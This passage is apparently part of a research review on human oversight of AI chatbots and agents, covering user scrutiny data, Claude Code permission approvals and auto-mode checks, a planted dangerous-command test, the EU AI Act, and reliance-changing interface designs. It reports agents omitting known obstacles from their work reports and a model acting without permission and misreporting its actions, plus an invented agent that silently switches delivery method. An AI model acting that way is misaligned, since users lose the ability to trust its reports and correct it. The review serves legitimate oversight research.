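| Repaired the problem directly, for example by supplying missing text | 61.8% |

Rewording the same request tended to work less well. The success of challenges is some evidence that users can steer a model, but it has three limits. People who challenge a model's reasoning probably know more about the subject. "Reasoning" here can also mean an argument in the answer, so the figure doesn't show that anyone read a trace. Finally, the labelling model judged the outcome from the conversation alone, so it might have counted it as a success when a user challenged a correct answer and a sycophantic model gave way.

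Friction also doesn't measure how often the model was wrong, because errors that users don't notice cause no friction. For example, the shop owner who was told to cancel her contract by email had a conversation with no friction.

All these percentages depend on how well a model can label conversations. The researchers tested each definition on ten conversations from a public dataset, where the model's labels initially matched their own 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until the labels matched on all ten. This doesn't show how accurate the labels are on new conversations. Privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the labels on the Claude.ai data.

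### How often people visibly question an answer

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked at single exchanges instead of whole conversations. They collected 489,283 pairs, each a model's answer and the user's next message, from two public datasets. ShareChat contains conversations that people chose to share publicly, and WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to make available for research.

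In 368,644 of the pairs, the user was replying to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A model sorted these replies into checking (asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?"), challenging (disputing the answer or proposing a correction), and accepting (carrying on without doing either). Biswas and Lin count checking and challenging as scrutiny, which they found in 28.7% of these exchanges.

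The rate could be too low or too high as a measure of how carefully people check. It leaves out anyone who looked the answer up elsewhere without saying so. It also leaves out the last answer in a conversation, which may be the one the user acts on, because no message follows it. But it counts "Are you sure?" as checking, even though the user is only asking the model that made the claim. One person reviewed a sample of the replies labelled as scrutiny and agreed with about nine in ten, but nobody measured how much scrutiny the labelling missed.

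Scrutiny was concentrated in some conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, scrutiny appeared in at least 71% of those exchanges. These sceptical conversations were more common when people opened with a request for technical help (14.0%) or information (12.4%) than for help with writing (5.2%). Quick feedback in technical work may explain part of the difference.

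Scrutinizing one answer did little to make users scrutinize the next. Users were 25.5 percentage points more likely to scrutinize an answer if they had scrutinized the previous one, but most of this gap arose because some conversations had more scrutiny throughout. Within the same conversation, the estimated effect ranged from −3 to +8 points, depending on the method.

Users often had little to inspect. An automated search flagged about 32% of the answers as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, whereas 1.3% contained a web address. In a small check, the search was right only about two thirds of the time, which would lower the first figure to about 21%. Some source links may also have been lost when the datasets were compiled. Even so, when an answer mentions "studies" without naming any, the user has to find them.

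When an answer came with a visible reasoning trace, scrutiny leaned towards challenging in ShareChat but towards checking in WildChat. Because these comparisons are between two kinds of scrutiny, they don't show whether people who could see a trace questioned the answer more often than people who couldn't. The datasets also contain different models and users, and Biswas and Lin did not assign traces at random, so the results neither support nor undermine the second premise.

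### Why the laboratory results look worse

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people followed about 80% of a chatbot's wrong answers, whereas users of real chatbots seem to often rework, question and correct the responses they get. Both findings can be true because they are based on different measures.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) separates reliance from scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking) and verification (checking it against another source). Studies often merge the three, but a person can be sceptical without verifying, or verify without finding the error. All 18 studies in the paper's review examine reliance, but only six examine verification and two examine scepticism. Usage data, by contrast, contain signs of scepticism and some attempts at verification but lack evidence about reliance, because they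 don't show which answers were wrong or what the users decided.

The laboratory figure is also a share of wrong answers only, while the 28.7% is a share of all checkable answers that received a reply, most of which were presumably right. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong, users question 287 of the 1,000, and questioning a wrong answer exposes the error half the time. If users question right and wrong answers equally often, they question about 29 of the wrong ones and accept 86. If they are three times as likely to question a wrong answer as a right one, they question about 72 of the wrong ones and accept 64. Users can therefore question answers often and still accept a large share of the wrong ones.

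Usage data can also make active users seem more careful than they are. In the experiment by Liu, Zhou and colleagues, some people questioned the model and then accepted its false explanation.

### Three ways to supervise an agent

The user of an agent has to supervise its actions as well as its answers, and can do this in three main ways. The user can approve or refuse actions before the agent takes them, let the agent work and interrupt to stop or redirect it, or review what it has done once it has finished.

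If the shop owner let an agent use her mailbox, she could approve the email to the supplier by clicking "yes" before the agent sent it, or interrupt the agent while it was drafting. Either could prevent the mistake. If she reviewed the email only after it was sent, she could still discover the mistake, but that would help only if she had time to send a letter before 31 December.

The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the agent originally asked for approval by default before changing any file or running any command. Users could instead let it approve its own actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how users' habits changed with experience.

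| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which Claude Code ran with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupted it | about 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent as they gain experience. New users approve each step and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the figures allow other explanations. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The heaviest users may also have been different from the start. Everyone in the data had signed up after mid-September 2025, so the approval figure for experienced users describes people who reached about 750 sessions within a few months, by early 2026.

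Users often interrupt an agent for reasons other than correcting it. Anthropic had a model classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, users supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who had got enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same mix applies to experienced users, they interrupted to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns.

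The agent also stops by itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra works similarly in Codex, its programming tool. The model can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply, but it waits when a decision is consequential. This helps only if the agent recognises that a decision is consequential, and in the contract example the model treated the form of notice as a detail.

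Human involvement was less common in more complex tasks. In a separate sample of actions by agents that Anthropic's business customers had built, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. These figures are upper limits, because the labelling model sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, though that is still a large number across millions of actions.

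### Whether approving each action catches dangerous ones

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission requests they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone doesn't show that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the proposed actions were harmless. To find out whether users notice dangerous actions, researchers have to plant some and see whether users reject them.

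Anthropic had a research company test how closely people supervise models, using 1,053 paid testers. They worked on programming tasks in an environment built for the study, and knew that they were being evaluated but not what for. At one point in each session, a permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text was dangerous, so approving it did no damage. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among those who saw it early in the session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

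An automatic check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. It uses a model to review each action and stops those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It missed only six of the commands that people refused. Adding human approval to the automatic check would therefore have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, a gain of about half a percentage point.

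The testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects, so 13.6% may be too low for real work. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to favour the automatic check, since fewer interruptions let its agent do more. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, and a check that blocked everything would catch all of them. The automatic check's value therefore also depends on how often it stops harmless actions, which the experiment did not measure. Still, the decline over a session is hard to explain except by fatigue or habit, and both should affect real users too.

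Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. The 97% approval rate covers only the requests users were still shown.

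In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most subscriptions, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode an automatic check approves or blocks actions, and users go back to approving them themselves if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval wear people out, but points out that the check missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems personally.

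Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of single actions. They may have rejected some plans because they changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong, but the difference is large. A plan comes once, at the start, and concerns what the user wants, while a permission request may be the sixtieth of the day and concern a command that the user doesn't fully understand.

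This matches how people share the work with the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, attributes to users about 70% of decisions about what to do, but only 20% of decisions about how to do it. On average, each user message set off about ten actions. Users whom the labelling model rated as experts in the task are best able to check the agent's work, but they also had the most to read, because each of their messages set off an average of about twelve actions and 3,200 words of output. Reading that output at 240 words a minute would take about 13 minutes, and longer if much of it was code.

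Expertise still seems to help when something goes wrong. In sessions that ran into trouble, 4% of novices and 15% of experts reached a success confirmed in the record, for example by a passing test. Novices gave up on 19% of such sessions without having produced any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The model inferred expertise partly from whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so this method may account for part of the link between expertise and success.

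### When the report leaves out an obstacle

As people approve fewer actions, they depend more on reviewing results, and they often read only the agent's own report. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, in two of its tests. The accompanying safety document, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes the models as more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work". On most other tests of this kind they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions, but other companies that build products on the models may not include such instructions.

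Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI had already dropped an earlier planned release after the model showed this problem in tests. It sometimes went ahead without permission and did not accurately disclose what it had or hadn't done.

An omission in an agent's final report can remove the one sign that anything went wrong if the user sees only the report, but it is just a nuisance if she watches the agent work. Suppose the shop owner tells an agent to send her cancellation notice by recorded post. The postal company's website rejects the order, so the agent emails the notice instead and reports, "I sent your cancellation notice on 30 December." This is true, but it gives her no reason to look further. If the agent had mentioned the failed order, she could have gone to the post office the next morning.

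Careful reading is little protection, since omissions are the flaw that readers noticed least in the experiment by Park, Deng and colleagues.

Omissions also make a report that mentions no problems less reassuring. Suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in 10% of tasks. If it fails to mention one in ten of these obstacles, about 1.1% of the reports that mention no problems leave one out. If it fails to mention four in ten, about 4.3% do. The user would have to check nearly four times as carefully to be equally safe, but the reports would look the same.

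A user can supervise an agent better by checking something the agent didn't write. The shop owner could ask for the postal receipt, and an accountant whose agent has added up a year of invoices could count the files in the folder. OpenAI withholds the full trace, which may also mention the obstacle.

### What European law expects of a human supervisor

The European Union's AI Act makes human supervision a legal requirement for systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used to select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 14 requires their developers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the supervisor to:

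- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign its supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore assumes that a trained person who can intervene, and who knows about automation bias, will generally intervene when it matters.

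The evidence from agents and chatbots gives reasons to doubt this. All of Anthropic's testers could refuse the dangerous command, but 86.4% approved it. Awareness of a risk also doesn't reliably change behaviour. Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings that AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects, and in an experiment by Jones, Wong and colleagues, people often followed an advisor they rated as unreliable. None of these studies tested trained supervisors of high-risk systems, who may do better because supervision is their job. But they may also face hundreds of similar decisions a day, and the testers got worse under that condition. The Act sets no minimum time for each decision.

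Anthropic argues that rules should not require people to approve every action, because this would slow them down without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic would benefit from such a policy, but its experiment supports the argument in the case of routine commands. Article 14 is mostly compatible with this argument, since it requires that supervisors be able to intervene and lets oversight measures vary with the risk, the setting and the system's autonomy. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two qualified people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. A second person adds little protection if both tend to approve whatever the system suggests.

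Article 14 does not apply yet. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for systems in the listed high-risk uses, including hiring and credit. The Digital Omnibus amendments moved this to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Neither date affects the shop owner, because a general chatbot that answers questions about a private contract is not a high-risk system under the Act.

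## Interface and model designs that change how people rely

Designers can try to stop a model's errors from doing harm by changing how the interface presents advice, changing the model, or adding a check that works even if the user reads carelessly.

### How to judge a design

A design succeeds only if it makes people better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a higher d′) or improves their final results, not if it just makes them accept fewer answers.

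On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer automatically has the right one, so the earlier formula for joint accuracy becomes:

Joint accuracy = p·aR + (1 − p)(1 − aW)

As before, p is the model's accuracy, and aR and aW are the shares of right and wrong answers that people accept. If a design lowers aR by x percentage points and aW by y, people's accuracy rises only if p is below y / (x + y). A design that lowers both rates by the same amount helps only when the model is wrong more than half the time. One that lowers aW by 20 points and aR by 5 helps only when the model is right less than 80% of the time. Such designs become harder to justify as models improve, unless accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

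### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing means making people engage with a problem before they take advice on it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied this to AI advice. They analysed the choices of 199 people who saw photos of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing versions, participants had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw either.

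| Picking the ingredient | No AI | Suggestion at once | Forcing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose correctly overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

These averages imply that people also accepted fewer of the AI's right suggestions, about 67% instead of 72%, and that their d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because right suggestions were three times as common as wrong ones. The three forcing versions did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting. In the hiring experiment, answering first did not stop the model's reasoning from swaying people.

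*Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026) tested six newer kinds of friction on 24 people writing short paragraphs. One required people to draft their own response before the model replied. The others required prompts of at least 20 words, limited the model to one sentence, limited it to questions, hid its reply after 15 seconds, or showed the reply only while the user held down four keys.

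All six designs increased people's workload and their sense that the text was their own, and all six took longer on average than writing without AI. People's scores for recalling their own text were about twice as high with the version that only asked questions as with an ordinary chatbot, but drafting a response first did not improve recall. Chen and Gero didn't measure whether anyone caught an error, which is the outcome that matters here. Friction can also fail, since their logs show that one participant met the 20-word minimum by typing strings of repeated letters and another pasted the model's earlier text back in.

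### Warnings, highlighted doubts and withheld answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three ways of changing the advice itself. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the LSAT and estimated how many beans were in two jars. Everyone answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. Depending on their group, participants saw one of four versions:

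- the plain advice;
- the same advice with a closing reminder to verify it;
- the advice with words highlighted where the model had given its own wording a low probability;
- an argument for the answer that never stated the answer.

The table covers only answers to the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice. The last column uses the formula above to show when the same changes would raise accuracy on yes-or-no questions.

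| Advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | Helps if the model is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | – |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | at any rate |
| Highlighting | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | under 56% of the time |
| Answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | under 70% of the time |

Bo and colleagues conclude that such interventions reduce over-reliance but generally don't improve appropriate reliance, because people also reject more good advice. Surprisingly for such a generic warning, the reminder did significantly improve the ratio of right to wrong advice that people accepted. But it had no such effect on the bean estimates, and the improvement only just reached significance in an experiment with many comparisons. Final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. The researchers also expect people to stop noticing a reminder that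 never changes.

Withholding the answer worked worst on the bean-estimation task, where people had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. If relying means moving more than halfway towards the advice, people with plain advice relied on 80% of the helpful estimates and 61% of the unhelpful ones. With the answer withheld, they relied on 45% of each, so they no longer distinguished between the two. Some probably skipped the last step because they didn't think it was worth the effort.

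Highlighting uncertain wording is a poor way to show which facts are in doubt, because a model can be uncertain which of two synonyms to use in a true sentence but confident in a false date. Participants also rated the highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful.

A warning might do more if it appeared only when something looked wrong. Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, built a browser extension that sends each exchange with ChatGPT or Claude to another company's model, which checks for problems such as invented facts, overconfidence and flattery. A label under the reply shows how many problems that model found. Forty-five frequent chatbot users ran the extension for two weeks, with its findings hidden in the first week and shown in the second.

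Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. Users asked for a source, checked a fact or challenged the model after 8.7% of flagged replies when the warnings were hidden and 10.8% when they were visible, a difference that was not statistically significant. Challenges and corrections rose from 2.4% to 6.2%, while requests for sources fell.

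The label can also read "No issues detected", and one participant felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". This reassurance could cancel out the benefit of flagging. Suppose 100 of the answers a user receives are wrong, and she normally checks 20% of all answers, so she finds 20 of the errors. A tool then flags 60 of the wrong answers. If she now checks 30% of the flagged answers and 5% of the others, she still finds only 20 errors. In a test on 100 conversations, the real tool agreed with the researchers in 75 cases about whether there was a problem.

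### Sources and visible contradictions

The designs described so far encourage doubt without giving people anything new to check. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied responses that give people something to check. They first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Suggested follow-up prompts rarely helped, since people gave the same answer in 44 of 47 cases when they tried the questions again. Sources were more useful. One question was how many grains of rice end up on the last square of a Go board if the number doubles on each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant accepted its answer until they checked the sources.

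In the main experiment, 308 people answered eight two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. The model's answer was right half the time, and participants saw it alone, with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
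|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, so they would help however accurate the model is. Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers. Even with sources, people did little better than chance on these deliberately difficult questions, perhaps because they opened a link only about 28% of the time. The links led to real, relevant and mostly accurate pages, and sources would protect people less if the links were broken or the pages repeated the model's mistake.

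Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the protection. It also raised acceptance of right answers. At these rates, sources alone work best when the model is right less than about 57% of the time, and sources with an explanation work best above that.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but put the country's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. People were more accurate with these explanations than with consistent ones for wrong answers. The researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, and three questions are too few to rule out other differences. But the result fits the evidence that readers notice contradictions more easily than omissions. It is also a reason for a summary to preserve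 any contradictions in the reasoning.

### Splitting advice into its parts

A recommendation often combines several kinds of evidence, and an interface can show what each kind suggests. This resembles showing arguments for and against an answer, which had promising but uncertain results in the exam experiment.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used car prices were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 judged each price from the car's photos, from its specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined verdict, and some also saw the two separate verdicts, an explanation, or both. The researchers selected cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether or not the separate verdicts agreed.

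| Shown | Right verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | d′ | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 56% | 0.31 | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72% | 64% | 0.24 | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 72% | 60% | 0.33 | 63.9% |
| With both | 77% | 65% | 0.38 | 66.9% |

Showing everything raised accuracy by five points, but d′, which measures how well people distinguished correct verdicts from incorrect ones, hardly changed. The improvement therefore came from people accepting more verdicts, both correct and incorrect. Accepting every verdict would have given them 75% accuracy. If the model had usually been wrong, the same increase in acceptance would have lowered accuracy.

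Across all four groups, people overruled the model in 30.5% of cases. They overruled a right verdict in 20.8% of all cases and a wrong one in 9.7%, so overruling was about twice as likely to add an error as to fix one. People were more likely to reject wrong verdicts (39%) than right ones (28%). But right verdicts were three times as common, so people would have had to reject wrong verdicts at three times the rate of right ones to match the model's accuracy.

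When the separate verdicts agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of right verdicts from 71% to 80%, but reduced the share of wrong verdicts that people overruled from 37.5% to 25%. Seeing disagreement changed almost nothing. Agreement was not evidence of accuracy in this experiment, and both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and explaining what the conflict means. That would help if conflicts predict errors, which they could not do in this experiment but may do in real products.

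### Models that ask before they answer

A clarifying question can prevent an error that someone would otherwise have to catch later. If the model had asked the shop owner whether her contract specified how to send notice, she might have found the clause about recorded post. The question must concern something the user knows or can look up, which was not always true of the pauses in Hippo.

Training often discourages such questions because it rewards each reply separately, and a direct answer looks more helpful than a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation.

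1. The model writes a possible reply.
2. A second model, playing a user with a particular goal, continues the conversation with it for a few turns. This produces a sample of possible futures.
3. Each future receives a score: task success − min(λ × length, 1) + interactivity. Here λ sets the penalty for length, and another model rates the interactivity.
4. The average score becomes the reward for the original reply, and training makes replies with high rewards more likely.

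The researchers applied this training to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and tested it with simulated users. The original model solved 11.0% of hard mathematics problems. Instructing it to ask questions raised the rate to 12.5%, though some of its questions were unnecessary. The best version of the training raised the rate to 16.5%. In a separate study, 201 people wrote documents with either a trained model or an ordinary one. The training increased their satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time they spent by 10.4%.

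Outcomes improved in the mathematics tests, but only with simulated users. The human study doesn't show whether people caught more errors, and satisfaction is weak evidence because people also like sycophantic models. The later training method by Chen, Wu and Leskovec addresses only the narrower problem of users giving details over several messages.

Clarification also matters when a harmless request looks harmful. Someone who asks how to impersonate a celebrity online may be planning a fraud or studying marketing. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, tested 14 models on 398 such requests, each with a harmless purpose. They listed the harmless information each user needed and measured how much of it the models supplied.

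| | Needed information supplied, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| First reply, purpose unstated | 10.5% to 37.6% |
| Purpose stated in the first message | about 25% to 72% |
| Longer conversation, purpose never explained | 15.3% to 49.6% |
| Longer conversation, purpose explained | 37.0% to 75.2% |

The score counts everything the model supplies during a conversation, which gives longer ones an advantage. The fairest comparison is therefore between the last two rows, where explaining the purpose helped much more than objecting or rephrasing.

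The explanation also made the replies riskier. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the worst reply in a conversation averaged 2.1 for GPT-5.4 without an explanation and 2.7 with one. The average rose from 1.7 to 2.1 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from 3.3 to 3.9 for Qwen3-Next-80B, close to the score of 4 at which Zheng and colleagues count a reply as harmful.

The simulated users volunteered their purpose, so the benchmark shows that models can use this information but not whether they ask for it. Because every stated purpose was genuine, the results also can't show how often a malicious user could get the same help with a false one.

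### Checks that do not depend on careful reading

A program can sometimes do the checking that people do badly. Lean is a proof assistant: a formal language with a small program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows. Few students can write Lean. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets students use it without learning the language.

1. A student types a proof in ordinary mathematical language or uploads a photo of it.
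2. A language model splits the proof into single claims and translates each into Lean.
3. The model tries to prove each claim, and Lean checks the attempts.
4. The system translates the formal claims and any error messages back into ordinary language. The student compares these claims with what they meant, then revises the proof.

The researchers analysed 23 sessions with linear algebra students, who submitted 137 proofs. Among the steps the system had translated faithfully, it rejected 40 of 1,020 correct ones and accepted one of 95 incorrect ones. That is a d′ of about 4, compared with 0.7 or less for people in the interface experiments above. The tasks differ, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to that alone. The system accepted the incorrect step because it mistook the step for a known fact, and it doesn't check known facts.

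The system was less accurate on whole proofs. It reported an error in 11 of the 56 fully correct proofs and marked another four as incomplete. Students still had to recognise false alarms, but they usually could.

Translation is the weak point, because Lean checks only the formal version. The system changed the meaning of 18 of 1,038 correct steps and 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, it repaired a small mistake, such as a missing transpose in a matrix calculation, without telling the student. A green mark beside such a step means that Lean verified the repaired version rather than what the student wrote. Students recognised 83% of the unfaithful translations, and some found their own mistakes that way. In three cases they overlooked the change, usually because the step had a green mark.

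The student therefore still has to compare two versions of a claim, but this is easier than judging a whole argument. Guo and colleagues had no comparison group using an ordinary chatbot, so their study doesn't show that students produced better proofs or learned more.

Lean can't determine what a contract requires, but simpler checks can apply the same principle. A contract tool could make the model quote the clause behind each piece of advice, and an ordinary program could confirm that the quoted words appear in the document. This would catch an invented clause, but not the clause the shop owner left out. She needs outside feedback to catch that omission, such as a reply from the supplier before the deadline.

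### What users will tolerate

Users can avoid friction by switching to another product, so companies have a reason to make their own as easy to use as possible. Some evidence supports this concern. In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. All three changes tested by Bo and colleagues made the advice seem less helpful. One participant in the study by Chen and Gero complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

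People tolerated the safety warnings better. Of the 45 users, 42 agreed that the extension did not interfere too much, and 33 thought the number of warnings was about right. But they were paid volunteers, and 89 other eligible people did not complete the setup and both weeks of the study. The warnings were also easy to ignore, which may explain why users tolerated them and why they had only a small effect.

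Still, some effective designs are popular. Sources added about 11 seconds per question when the model was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong, and people rated answers with sources as much better justified. People who worked with CollabLLM models were more satisfied and finished sooner. Companies therefore have commercial reasons to offer good sources and useful questions, but may leave less popular checks to regulators, employers or independent tools. For this reason, Elangovan and colleagues designed their extension to work without the chatbot company's cooperation.

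Designers can also add friction only at the few steps where an error would do serious harm. Thirty extra seconds on each of 60 replies would add half an hour to a user's day. If she instead spent five minutes checking only the email that ends a contract, she would have less reason to look for a way around the check.

### The designs compared

| Design | What it changes | Evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
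| Answering first, waiting or clicking | When people see the advice | Fewer wrong suggestions accepted, but no better overall accuracy (Buçinca and colleagues) | Time and a more complex system |
| Reminder to verify | Readiness to doubt | Better discrimination on logic questions, but not on estimates (Bo and colleagues) | Very little, but the effect may fade |
| Highlighting uncertain words | Where people look | Less advice accepted, right or wrong (Bo and colleagues) | Time and lower ratings |
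| Withholding the answer | Effort needed to use the advice | Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no discrimination left on estimates (Bo and colleagues) | Up to twice the time |
| Friction at each turn | How people request and read replies | Stronger sense of ownership; error-catching untested (Chen and Gero) | Slower than writing alone; workarounds |
| Real-time warnings | Awareness of particular problems | More awareness, no significant change in scrutiny (Elangovan and colleagues) | False alarms and false reassurance |
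| Sources | What people can check | More right and fewer wrong answers accepted (Kim and colleagues) | 11 to 30 seconds per question |
| Splitting the advice | Which parts of the advice people see | More acceptance, little change in discrimination (Mishra and colleagues) | Fewer errors caught when the parts agree |
| Explaining the purpose of a request | What the model knows about the user's intent | Much more useful help, with simulated users (Zheng and colleagues) | Somewhat riskier replies; false stories untested |
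| Training for whole conversations | When the model asks or answers | Better results with simulated users; real users more satisfied (Wu, Galley and colleagues) | Extra training; effect on error-catching unknown |
| Formal checking | Who checks the steps | Almost no faithfully translated errors passed (Guo and colleagues) | False alarms; users must check the translation; few suitable tasks |
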